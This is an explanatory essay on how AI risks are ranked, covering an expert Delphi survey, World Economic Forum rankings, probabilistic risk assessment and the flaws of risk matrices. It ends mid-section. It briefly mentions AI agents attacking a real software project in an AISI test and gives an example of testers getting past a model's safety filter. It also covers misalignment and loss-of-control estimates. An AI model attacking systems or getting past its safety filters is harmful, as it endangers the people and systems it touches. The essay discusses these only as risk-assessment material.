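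Part of the problem was that the evidence was uneven. Analysts had tested the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes against extensive data, but the bioterrorism model needed far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support.

Terrorists, unlike floods, also react to defences. The department often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, which assumes that the three are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that terrorists attack a stadium, a 50% chance that an attack succeeds, and $100 million of damage if it does. The expected loss is $5 million. If guards cut the chance of success to 10%, the formula predicts a loss of $1 million. But the terrorists might notice the guards and switch to a railway station, where an attack has a 50% chance of success and would do $80 million of damage. The expected loss would then be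 $4 million, so the guards would reduce it by $1 million instead of the $4 million that the formula predicts.

The department still had to divide its money. The committee found that FEMA's formulas for homeland security grants mostly used population as a stand-in for risk, and told the agency to say so explicitly. Officials who can't agree on a measure of risk may instead use whatever figures are available.

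The committee was more optimistic about using one model to compare ways of reducing risk. A hospital could compare two backup power systems by the cost of each day of electricity they would supply, because both do the same job. It wouldn't have to decide whether storms or sabotage were the worse threat, since either system would supply power after both. If the hospital had to choose between backup power and a stock of vaccines, it would again have to compare different kinds of harm.

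## What expert surveys find when they rank AI risks

Researchers have few records for comparing AI risks as different as a wave of scams and a coup, so some ask experts instead. Most earlier surveys asked about the danger from AI as a whole, but Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 separate risks, so their results are a good test of whether expert opinion supports a single ranking.

### How the Delphi study worked

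Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could then revise their own answers.

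The 24 risks were the subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew the subject, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

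They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The points let an expert who expected minor harm but saw a small chance of catastrophe put 90 points on minor and 10 on catastrophic. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers turned such answers into one number, called expected or mean severity. They numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each by its share of the points, so this expert's answer comes to (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 5) = 2.3.

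Mean severity differs from severity in the ordinary sense because it also depends on likelihood. Suppose an expert thinks a risk has a 1% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise do no harm. Its mean severity is (0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 5) = 1.04, which is close to the minimum score of 1 even though killing everyone scores the maximum of 5.

### The top five

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states, and "false information" means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, such as bad medical advice.

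| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval for that chance | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

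Biological weapons fall under two categories, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Concentration of power ranks fourth. Fraud ranks outside the top five, as does AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control.

The differences in mean severity are tiny. Three risks tie at 3.49, and the fifth is 0.05 behind them. An expert could create a gap of that size by moving five of the 100 points from severe to substantial.

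The chances of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals all overlap between about 17% and 18%. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, so it is better to estimate the difference itself. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts dangerous capabilities 8.7 percentage points above false information, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points. It puts them only half a point above weapons and cyberattacks, with an interval from about 7 points below to 8 points above. This calculation treats the groups of raters as separate, although some people rated both risks. The data therefore support a partial ranking at most, with dangerous capabilities probably above false information and most of the other pairs undecided.

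These intervals also show only how much the average depends on who happened to take part, because Saeri and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly redrawing answers at random from their panel. The intervals won't reveal a mistake that nearly all experts in the field share.

An average can also hide disagreement. The average is 20% if every expert gives a catastrophe a 20% chance, but also if half of them say 0% and the other half say 40%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no record of past catastrophes, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime. The researchers set a threshold for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, but not on how severe it is, so it would be wrong to call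 the top five a consensus.

### What the experts counted as catastrophic

Saeri and colleagues gave the experts a severity rubric so that harms as different as scams and coups could be rated on one scale. The rubric is a table that defines each level of harm in ten areas. The researchers adapted it from two existing frameworks and tested it on six people. Here are the top three levels for three of the areas.

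| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

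Without something like this, a fraud specialist and an elections specialist could both write "severe" and mean very different things.

But harms on the same level may not be equally bad. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, and a financial loss that large is on the same top level as human extinction. The rubric puts $100 billion of damage on a par with a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death, while American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore reach the top level much more easily than one that mainly kills people.

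Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. Their scale also has a gap, since a $50 billion loss fits no level. Their first draft started the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but they raised it to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion in damage every year. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

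Some participants also objected to the rubric. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if people in general were flourishing. Others wrote that AI-enabled scams or cyberattacks had already passed the threshold, which they took to be $20 billion a year for five years. The rubric has no rule for whether many small losses count the same as one disaster, or whether to subtract benefits. Experts who answered these questions differently would give different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

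The experts also disagreed about how to score risks that lead to other harms. One gave lack of transparency a low chance of doing harm, reasoning that its bad effects belong under other risks. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms. At least one expert revised the scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harms can be traced back to racing. Competitive dynamics may rank in the top five partly because of damage that other experts counted under weapons or misalignment.

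None of the rubric's ten areas covers AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer or have rights, so Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column on human rights. The experts found this difficult. One was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought that if there was, the suffering might exceed that of all factory farming ever. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgement that it doesn't matter.

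### How the order changes with the question

Saeri and colleagues also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the risks that most concerned them over the next five years. The table compares the top five risks on that question with the top five on two other measures.

| Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations | Share of experts who chose it as a top concern |
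| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities, 3.49 | Dangerous capabilities, 12% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 12% | Power centralization, 23.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 | Environmental harm, 12% | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| Power centralization, 3.47 | Inequality and unemployment, 11% | Loss of consensus reality, 21.6% |
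| False information, 3.44 | Power centralization, 11% | Dangerous capabilities, 21.6% |

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization appear in all three columns. This is decent evidence that the experts consider them among the most serious AI risks, whatever their order. The other risks in each column depend on which question the experts were asked.

Competitive dynamics ties for first place by mean severity, but its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 16.6% under business as usual to 7% with mitigations. Misalignment falls from about 17% to 9%. Under business as usual, misalignment has a higher chance of causing a catastrophe than false information, although false information has a higher mean severity. Environmental harm is outside the top five under business as usual, but with mitigations its chance of causing a catastrophe is 12%, the same as for dangerous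 capabilities.

Experts may think that cheap measures work better against races than against pollution. One wrote that developers could make the race less intense fairly easily, for example by forming a mutual insurance company that sets safety standards for its members, but was less sure about races between countries. Saeri and colleagues mention two other explanations for the larger falls: people may already be working on those risks, or risks that started higher may have had more room to fall. Their data can't distinguish between these three explanations. The survey described pragmatic mitigations in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. Only 34 people rated environmental harm.

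Overreliance, which covers people trusting or depending on AI too much, shows an even larger difference, ranking 8th by concern and 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that respondents may choose prominent risks from outside their own field, or may worry about things the rubric doesn't measure. Some written comments fit the second explanation. One expert chose overreliance because it gradually wears away human judgement and becomes very hard to reverse, and the rubric has no column for lost judgement.

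Another expert chose the loss of human agency because the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. That is a good reason to worry about a risk now, even if most of its harm would occur much later, but it wouldn't raise the risk's severity score for 2025 to 2030.

The list of concerns also depends on how risks are divided. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) are closely related. If they were a single risk, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many chose both. It would replace weapons in first place unless at least 16.9% of the panel chose both.

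A particular organisation may need yet another ranking. Experts rated finance as highly vulnerable to fraud, which is outside the general top five, and health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, which ranks 20th. A hospital that copied the general list would put overreliance, one of its main problems, near the bottom.

### Objections to the probabilities

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Even with mitigations, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), study co-author Neil Thompson says people would treat risks at that level as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

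Thompson's comparison is persuasive if the catastrophe is a disaster that kills a million people, but much weaker if it is $100 billion of scattered losses. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people worldwide every year, so cars would do catastrophic harm by the same rubric if yearly totals count, yet governments tolerate them because they are useful. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the rubric could move some risks above or below it.

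According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warn against combining the separate probabilities into one figure for AI, because the categories overlap. A University of Queensland press release (2026) nonetheless reports that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years. That is true but uninformative, because the figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 21.5%. Even 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

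Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asking how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would hardly change, AI may have become associated with these dangers without making them worse.

This is a fair objection, and the study can't resolve it because neither scenario describes a world without AI. One participant raised a similar question about biased systems, asking whether to count all the harm they do or only the harm beyond what would have happened otherwise. The answer could change the order of the risks as well as their size. Cyberattacks and inequality would do plenty of damage without AI, so subtracting that damage might lower their scores a lot, but it would not lower the score for misaligned AI, which can't exist without AI.

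The choice of experts is another weakness. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that specialists may be especially alarmed about their own subject.

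Different people rated different risks, so some groups may have exaggerated more than others. A more anxious group of specialists could move its own risk up the list, and readers could not detect this from the published averages. If every group exaggerated to the same extent, the percentages would be too high but the order would not change.

The answers are also more than a year old. The last round ended about eight months before agents attacked a real software project in AISI's July 2026 test, so a panel asked today might rate misalignment differently.

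### Domain experts and forecasters

The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, and few people have tested how accurately such specialists forecast. Forecasting tournaments often recruit superforecasters, people who have predicted past events unusually accurately. Saeri and colleagues instead chose specialists because they thought generalists would not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a better reason to trust the specialists' comparisons between risks than to trust their percentages.

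The tournament and Delphi estimates differ widely but are compatible, because they use different thresholds for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with their own panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi threshold was 1 million deaths or any of several other harms. A pandemic the size of COVID-19, which killed many millions of people, would meet the Delphi threshold but fall far short of the one used in the tournaments.

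Specialists and forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question, so definitions do not fully explain their disagreement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters have the better general record, but it comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than both groups in the tournament had predicted, and the superforecasters' predictions were further off. But predicting progress in mathematics differs from predicting a catastrophe, and nobody can yet score either group on catastrophes.

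Saeri and colleagues defend their numbers by saying that their estimates agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. They cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because 2% and 20% are within an order of magnitude of each other, and a government might respond very differently to each.

### AI among the world's other risks

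The Delphi study compares AI risks only with each other. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) includes harm from AI in a list of 33 dangers, alongside others such as war, inflation and floods. The Forum used 1,302 responses collected from its network in August and September 2025. About 38% of the respondents worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society and 10% in government. They did not need expertise in AI to take part.

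Survey respondents rated the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low ranking over two years. Respondents may see harm from AI as relatively distant, or they may count it under other entries, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, a particular AI risk may be ranked under one of those other entries. The table gives the closest entry for each of the four example risks, though all but the last also include plenty of harm unrelated to AI.

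| AI risk | Closest entry on the Forum's list | Over two years | Over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Cyber insecurity, which includes online fraud | 6th | 8th |
| Biological weapons | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Concentration of power | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15th | 11th |
| Loss of control | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |

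The entry for loss of control ranks last of the four over two years and first over ten. Other slow dangers also rank higher over ten years. Biodiversity loss rises from 26th to 2nd, while geoeconomic confrontation, such as tariffs and sanctions, drops from 1st to 19th. A list of the "most severe" risks therefore means little unless it states the period it covers. A minister with two years left in office and a pension fund with obligations in 2060 could agree on every estimate and still need different lists.

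The ratings do not show why AI ranks higher over the longer term. Respondents might expect the harm to begin several years from now, or to begin soon and build up. A harm that has already begun to build up may need planners' attention this year, even if it ranks 30th.

AI's rank also depends on how the Forum asks the question. When respondents had to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came 8th, chosen by only 4% of them, or about 50 people. With 33 options, a small group of very worried people can lift a risk into the top ten, but they have much less effect on an average of everybody's ratings.

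Rankings also depend on who is asked. The World Economic Forum asked more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. German executives named harm from AI more often than any other threat, and it came second in Ghana and third in Indonesia. The Forum's global panel, surveyed separately and also looking two years ahead, had ranked it 30th.

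Expert rankings also change from year to year. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), only two technological risks were among the top risks in 2022. Cyber insecurity was 7th in the two-year ranking, and adverse technological advances were 8th in the ten-year ranking. The ten-year top ten now includes three technological risks, with misinformation 4th, AI 5th and cyber insecurity 8th.

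The Delphi study's five-year period falls between the Forum's two periods. Saeri and colleagues thought a shorter period would tie experts too closely to current systems and a longer one would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves out harms that would arrive just after the deadline. One expert, for example, thought catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were unlikely before 2030 but reasonably likely in the decade after.

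## What is lost when several dimensions become one score

Suppose a ministry can afford one safety programme a year. In the first year it can save the public £200 million in fraud losses or prevent 20 deaths from biological attacks, and it chooses to reduce fraud losses. In the second year it can save another £200 million or prevent 5 deaths, and it chooses to prevent the deaths. After two years it has saved £200 million and prevented 5 deaths. If it had made the opposite choice each year, it would have saved the same £200 million and prevented 20 deaths.

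The ministry's first choice implies that preventing a death is worth less than £10 million, and its second implies that it is worth more than £40 million. Using any single figure in both years would have avoided the mistake. This is the best argument for putting harms on one scale. Every way of dividing a limited budget implies some weights, and other people can only criticise weights they can see.

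The usual common scale is expected harm. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability (p) of each by its loss (L), and adds the results:

expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

For example, a series of cyberattacks might have a 90% chance of doing no damage, a 9% chance of costing £10 million and a 1% chance of costing £1 billion. The expected harm is £0.9 million + £10 million = £10.9 million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the outcome that has only a 1% chance. If the outcomes include several kinds of harm, such as deaths and lost money, the analyst also needs a weight for each kind.

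Like the mean-severity scores from Saeri and colleagues, expected harm includes likelihood as well as severity.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have a well-established way to estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, breaks a disaster into steps that people can study separately. For example, if a reactor's cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start 1 time in 50, both will fail together about once in 5,000 years.

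*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most thorough attempt to do this for AI. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, and it can fail in ways nobody has listed. The method therefore starts with a catalogue of what a system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could damage, which assessors then work through.

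1. They take one item, such as knowledge of biochemistry, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same.
2. They trace a path from that item to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.
3. They estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier steps, and record their evidence and assumptions.
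4. They give the harm one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and one of nine likelihood levels, which run from about even odds to less than one in a trillion.
5. They use a table to convert the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Suppose testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of their attempts. Assessors could use this as partial evidence for the probability of one step in a path to harm. If they also estimate a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries and a 1% chance that an attack kills people once the attacker is past the filter, the whole path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.03%. Only the 30% comes from a test, but critics can see and dispute all three numbers, which is better than just calling an attack "plausible".

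The method is limited by the available evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that its estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them. Their tool was a spreadsheet in early testing, and they had not yet published full case studies.

They also warn that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information about how its risks differ and interact, so they report separate results for six areas, including public health and critical infrastructure. Their report card also gives an overall level, but this is the highest level that any scenario reached, so one level-7 scenario gives a system the same rating as fifty would.

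### Averaging severity levels

Many rankings use average severity levels instead of estimated losses. The table compares two invented risks on the five-level scale from Saeri and colleagues' survey, where "substantial" means up to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths.

| Risk | Negligible (1) | Substantial (3) | Catastrophic (5) | Average level | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
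| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | At most 99 |
| B | 55% | 0% | 45% | 2.8 | More than 450,000 |

Risk A ranks higher, although risk B has more than 4,500 times as many expected deaths. This happens because the numbering puts catastrophic harm only two steps above substantial harm. If a risk is otherwise negligible, a 1% chance of catastrophic harm raises its average by 0.04, and so does a 2% chance of substantial harm. The two chances count equally in the score, although the first means at least 10,000 expected deaths and the second means at most 2.

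An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its levels, so an analyst could equally number them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A then scores 4 and B scores (0.55 × 1) + (0.45 × 16) = 7.75, which reverses their order. The ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either numbering.

The median avoids arithmetic on the labels, but it hides the catastrophe completely. A's median level is 3 and B's is 1.

For some pairs of risks, no renumbering of the levels can reverse which has the higher average. This is true when, for every level, one risk is at least as likely as the other to reach that level or a worse one. A and B fail this test, because A is more likely to reach level 3 and B is more likely to reach level 5. The test requires the probabilities for each level, which can't be recovered from the averages alone. Saeri and colleagues made their data public, so anyone could run the test on the experts' probabilities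 for the 24 risks.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix, like the one in Britain's risk register, is a grid of likelihood against severity with a colour or score in each cell. In a mathematical study of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can even rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

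Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks get the highest frequency rating, but the small one is rated negligible in severity, so its overall rating is medium while the other's is high. Over a week, the "medium" leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the "high" one. The high rating might still be right if 10 pounds of fuel in one puddle is a fire hazard. But if the concern is the total amount of fuel in the soil, the order is wrong, and treating a week's leakage as one event would correct it.

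Matrices do worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose a matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for loss, divided at £50 million. A risk is low if both its probability and its loss are in the lower band, and medium if just one is in the upper band.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 35% | £40 million | Low | £14 million |
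| Y | 65% | £10 million | Medium | £6.5 million |
| Z | 10% | £65 million | Medium | £6.5 million |

X has the lowest rating, but its expected loss is more than twice that of either other risk. Someone who chose between X and Y by flipping a coin would pick the larger risk half the time, but someone who followed the matrix would never pick it. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks with this pattern. AI risks largely fit it, since scams happen every day and the worst catastrophes have never happened.

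The ranking can also depend on which end of the scale counts as worst. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, summarises a review of 30 oil and gas papers that recommended risk matrices. Five of the papers used low numbers for bad outcomes, and the rest used high ones. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, fraud gets 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while a biological attack gets 2 and 4. Multiplying gives fraud 5 and the attack 8, so the attack ranks first. If the same judgements are recorded with 1 as worst, fraud gets 1 and 5, and the attack gets 4 and 2. The products are still 5 and 8, but fraud now ranks first because lower scores are worse.

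The top band can be as coarse as the one in Britain's register. In an example from JPT, the top band starts at $20 million, so a loss just above that gets the same score as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, discusses a US Army matrix with a weight of 0.6 for consequences and 0.4 for likelihood, and no explanation of either. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, and so does a marginal loss that is highly likely. (Wall describes the scores as products, but the numbers in the matrix are weighted sums. In a product, the weights would multiply every score by 0.24 and leave the order unchanged.)

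Defenders of matrices say that they are often the only option because there is little or no numerical data, and that a coloured grid helps people communicate. The second point has some force, since a meeting to fill in a crude grid may bring up a danger that nobody had mentioned. Managers also rarely have to compare hazards chosen at random. Still, the research summarised in JPT found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

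The argument that numbers are scarce is weaker, because choosing a band already requires an estimate. Someone who can give a risk a probability of 5% to 25% and a loss of £10 million to £50 million can multiply the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get an expected loss of £0.5 million to £12.5 million. That range is wide but more informative than a colour rating.

Krisper wants engineers to replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, whereas Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining carefully the judgements they contain. Cox's advice seems about right for a first sort, since a risk in a higher band on both axes has a higher expected harm. Wisakanto and colleagues' AI method also ends in a matrix, so it has some of the same problems. If each band covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

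### How weights change the order

Combining different kinds of harm into one score requires a judgment about how much each kind should count, which better arithmetic cannot settle. Suppose a drone attack kills 1,000 people, and a coup kills 100 people and takes away the political freedom of a million others for a year before collapsing. To compare them, an analyst has to decide how many years of lost political freedom are as bad as one death.

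| Years of lost freedom as bad as one death | Attack, in deaths | Coup, in deaths or equivalent | Worse event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100 + 2,000 = 2,100 | Coup |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 | Coup |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 + 500 = 600 | Attack |

The ranking of the two events reverses at about 1,111 years. People who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about which event was worse, and they could not learn which weight to use from more research on drones or coups.

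Weights matter even if all the harm is financial. Risk analysts traditionally ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the outcome would be. Wall thinks they should also ask how the decision maker feels about that outcome. His example is a forecast of the total cost of earthquakes over 20 years. To the decision maker, costs below a reference point of 20 feel like gains and costs above it feel like losses, which count for much more. The probability-weighted average of these feelings is −8.431, so Wall calls the risk significant. If the reference point were above 27.772, the risk would be insignificant, even with the same forecast.

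This is a realistic account of how people react to losses, but it would be a bad rule for a government, because almost any danger would count as insignificant once the government got used to it. Expected deaths don't depend on what anyone is used to, but ranking by them means that a 1% chance of a million deaths counts exactly as much as 10,000 certain deaths. Someone might reasonably think the first is worse, since a country might never recover from losing a million people at once.

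### Harms with no common measure

Some philosophers doubt that a correct weight exists. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

As with the cracked wall and the roof, the evidence for this is that a small change would settle a tie but does not settle this comparison. Someone who cannot say whether the attack or the coup was worse probably still couldn't after learning that the attack killed 1,001 people instead of 1,000.

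Raz also thought that refusing certain trades is part of what it means to value some things. Someone who would give up a friend for enough money doesn't value friendship in the usual way. By similar reasoning, a government that puts a price on its citizens' political rights may have misunderstood what rights are.

Governments' spending choices need not imply a stable price for political rights, though an economist might say that governments put a price on those rights whenever they pay for election monitors instead of ambulances. The ministry with the fraud programme valued a prevented death at under £10 million one year and over £40 million the next.

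Ruth Chang offers a better reply. People can easily compare very different things if one is extreme enough. A million deaths are plainly worse than a one-day ban on a newspaper. If the number of deaths falls by one at a time, it would be odd for a single death to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Chang concludes that hard cases are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks such cases are vague instead, just as it is vague how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. There may also be an exact weight that nobody knows.

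These views lead to much the same result in practice for someone ranking risks. Nobody can defend an exact exchange rate between deaths and political freedom, but people can rule out some rates as absurd. If one harm is worse at every rate they consider reasonable, they can rank it higher without deciding which view is right. If they consider both 1,000 and 2,000 years per death reasonable, they cannot rank the attack and the coup.

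### When the quality of evidence changes the severity score

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists 37 risks from the accounts, passwords and access keys that AI agents use. It rates the severity of each risk as critical, high or medium by combining its impact with its likelihood. Documented incidents, recognition by regulators, industry surveys and reports of attacks by states can raise the rating.

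For example, Kurtz and Krawiecka rate access keys that nobody ever changes as a critical risk, partly because a Chinese state-sponsored group used stolen keys to get into companies' systems. They expect risks to the physical infrastructure behind AI to grow, but rate them as only medium because attackers have not yet visibly exploited them on a large scale. They acknowledge that their ratings are structured expert judgements without statistical validation.

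This approach makes sense for a security manager deciding what to fix this month, since attackers will probably keep using a method that works. But when used to measure how bad the harm would be, it gives anything new a lower score. A rating can rise only because a victim published an account of an attack. Under the same rules, concentration of power through AI would probably stay at medium until somebody used AI to seize power or regulators made the risk a priority.

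Wisakanto and colleagues, by contrast, have assessors who disagree compare reasons and revise their estimates, and then the team keeps the highest well-justified one. Suppose five assessors put the probability of a familiar risk at 0.8%, 0.9%, 1%, 1.1% and 1.2%, and that of a novel risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 10%. Both medians are 1%, but the highest estimates are 1.2% and 10%, so the novel risk ranks far above the familiar one because people understand it less. Asking more assessors can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, so a risk might also move up the list because more people assessed it.

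It is sensible to be more cautious when data is missing and the stakes are high, since underestimating a catastrophe may do far more harm than overestimating it. But a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a high one came from strong evidence of danger or from one worried assessor.

Krisper objects to a similar mixture in failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies scores for a fault's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect. A dangerous fault can rank low because inspectors can spot it easily. This is reasonable if they will spot it before it hurts anyone, but a low score doesn't show whether the fault is mild or just easy to find.

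Recording the quality of the evidence in a separate column avoids these problems. A cautious official can still give extra money to poorly understood risks, and others can see that caution was the reason.

### When probability ranges overlap

If an analyst can only give a range of probabilities for a poorly understood risk, its expected harm is also a range. Suppose an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over AI would each kill 10 million people. The probability ranges below are invented.

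| Risk | Probability | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% to 3% | 100,000 to 300,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% to 10% | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |

The ranges don't settle which risk is larger, because loss of control might be either the smaller or the larger of the two. Comparing the middle of each range doesn't settle it either, because the order depends on how the middle is calculated. Loss of control ranks first by ordinary midpoints, at 5.05% compared with 2% for the pandemic, but the pandemic ranks first by geometric means, which suit numbers that vary by factors of ten, at about 1.7% compared with 1%.

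Two risks can sometimes be ranked even when their probability ranges overlap. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack on a hospital is between 1% and 10%, and the chance of one on any public building, including hospitals, is between 2% and 20%. The second event can't be less likely than the first, because every attack on a hospital is also an attack on a public building. The right test is therefore to compare the two risks under every set of probabilities that the analyst considers possible, and to rank them only if the same one is worse each time.

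People who prefer single numbers can fairly reply that officials have to act, and that a nervous analyst could make every range so wide that no risks can be ranked. Analysts can meet both concerns by giving a best estimate along with each range. Officials can then act on the estimates while knowing that the ranking could easily be wrong.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision, but they lose some of that benefit when they convert the bands into a single risk level. They suggest research into error bars as a next step.

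### AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to rank AI harms without any numbers for severity. It uses 816 expert annotations of real incidents, which record the kind of harm and the group affected. It puts nine groups in order of severity, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5) and vulnerable groups (7) to the general public (9). This order is only an illustration, and users can choose their own. For each kind of harm, the method calculates how often each group was affected and turns the results into a score between 0 and 1.

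Political and economic harms score highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Financial and business harms score lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

They explain the score with a curve like the ones economists use to measure inequality. With nine groups, their formula simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) ÷ 9

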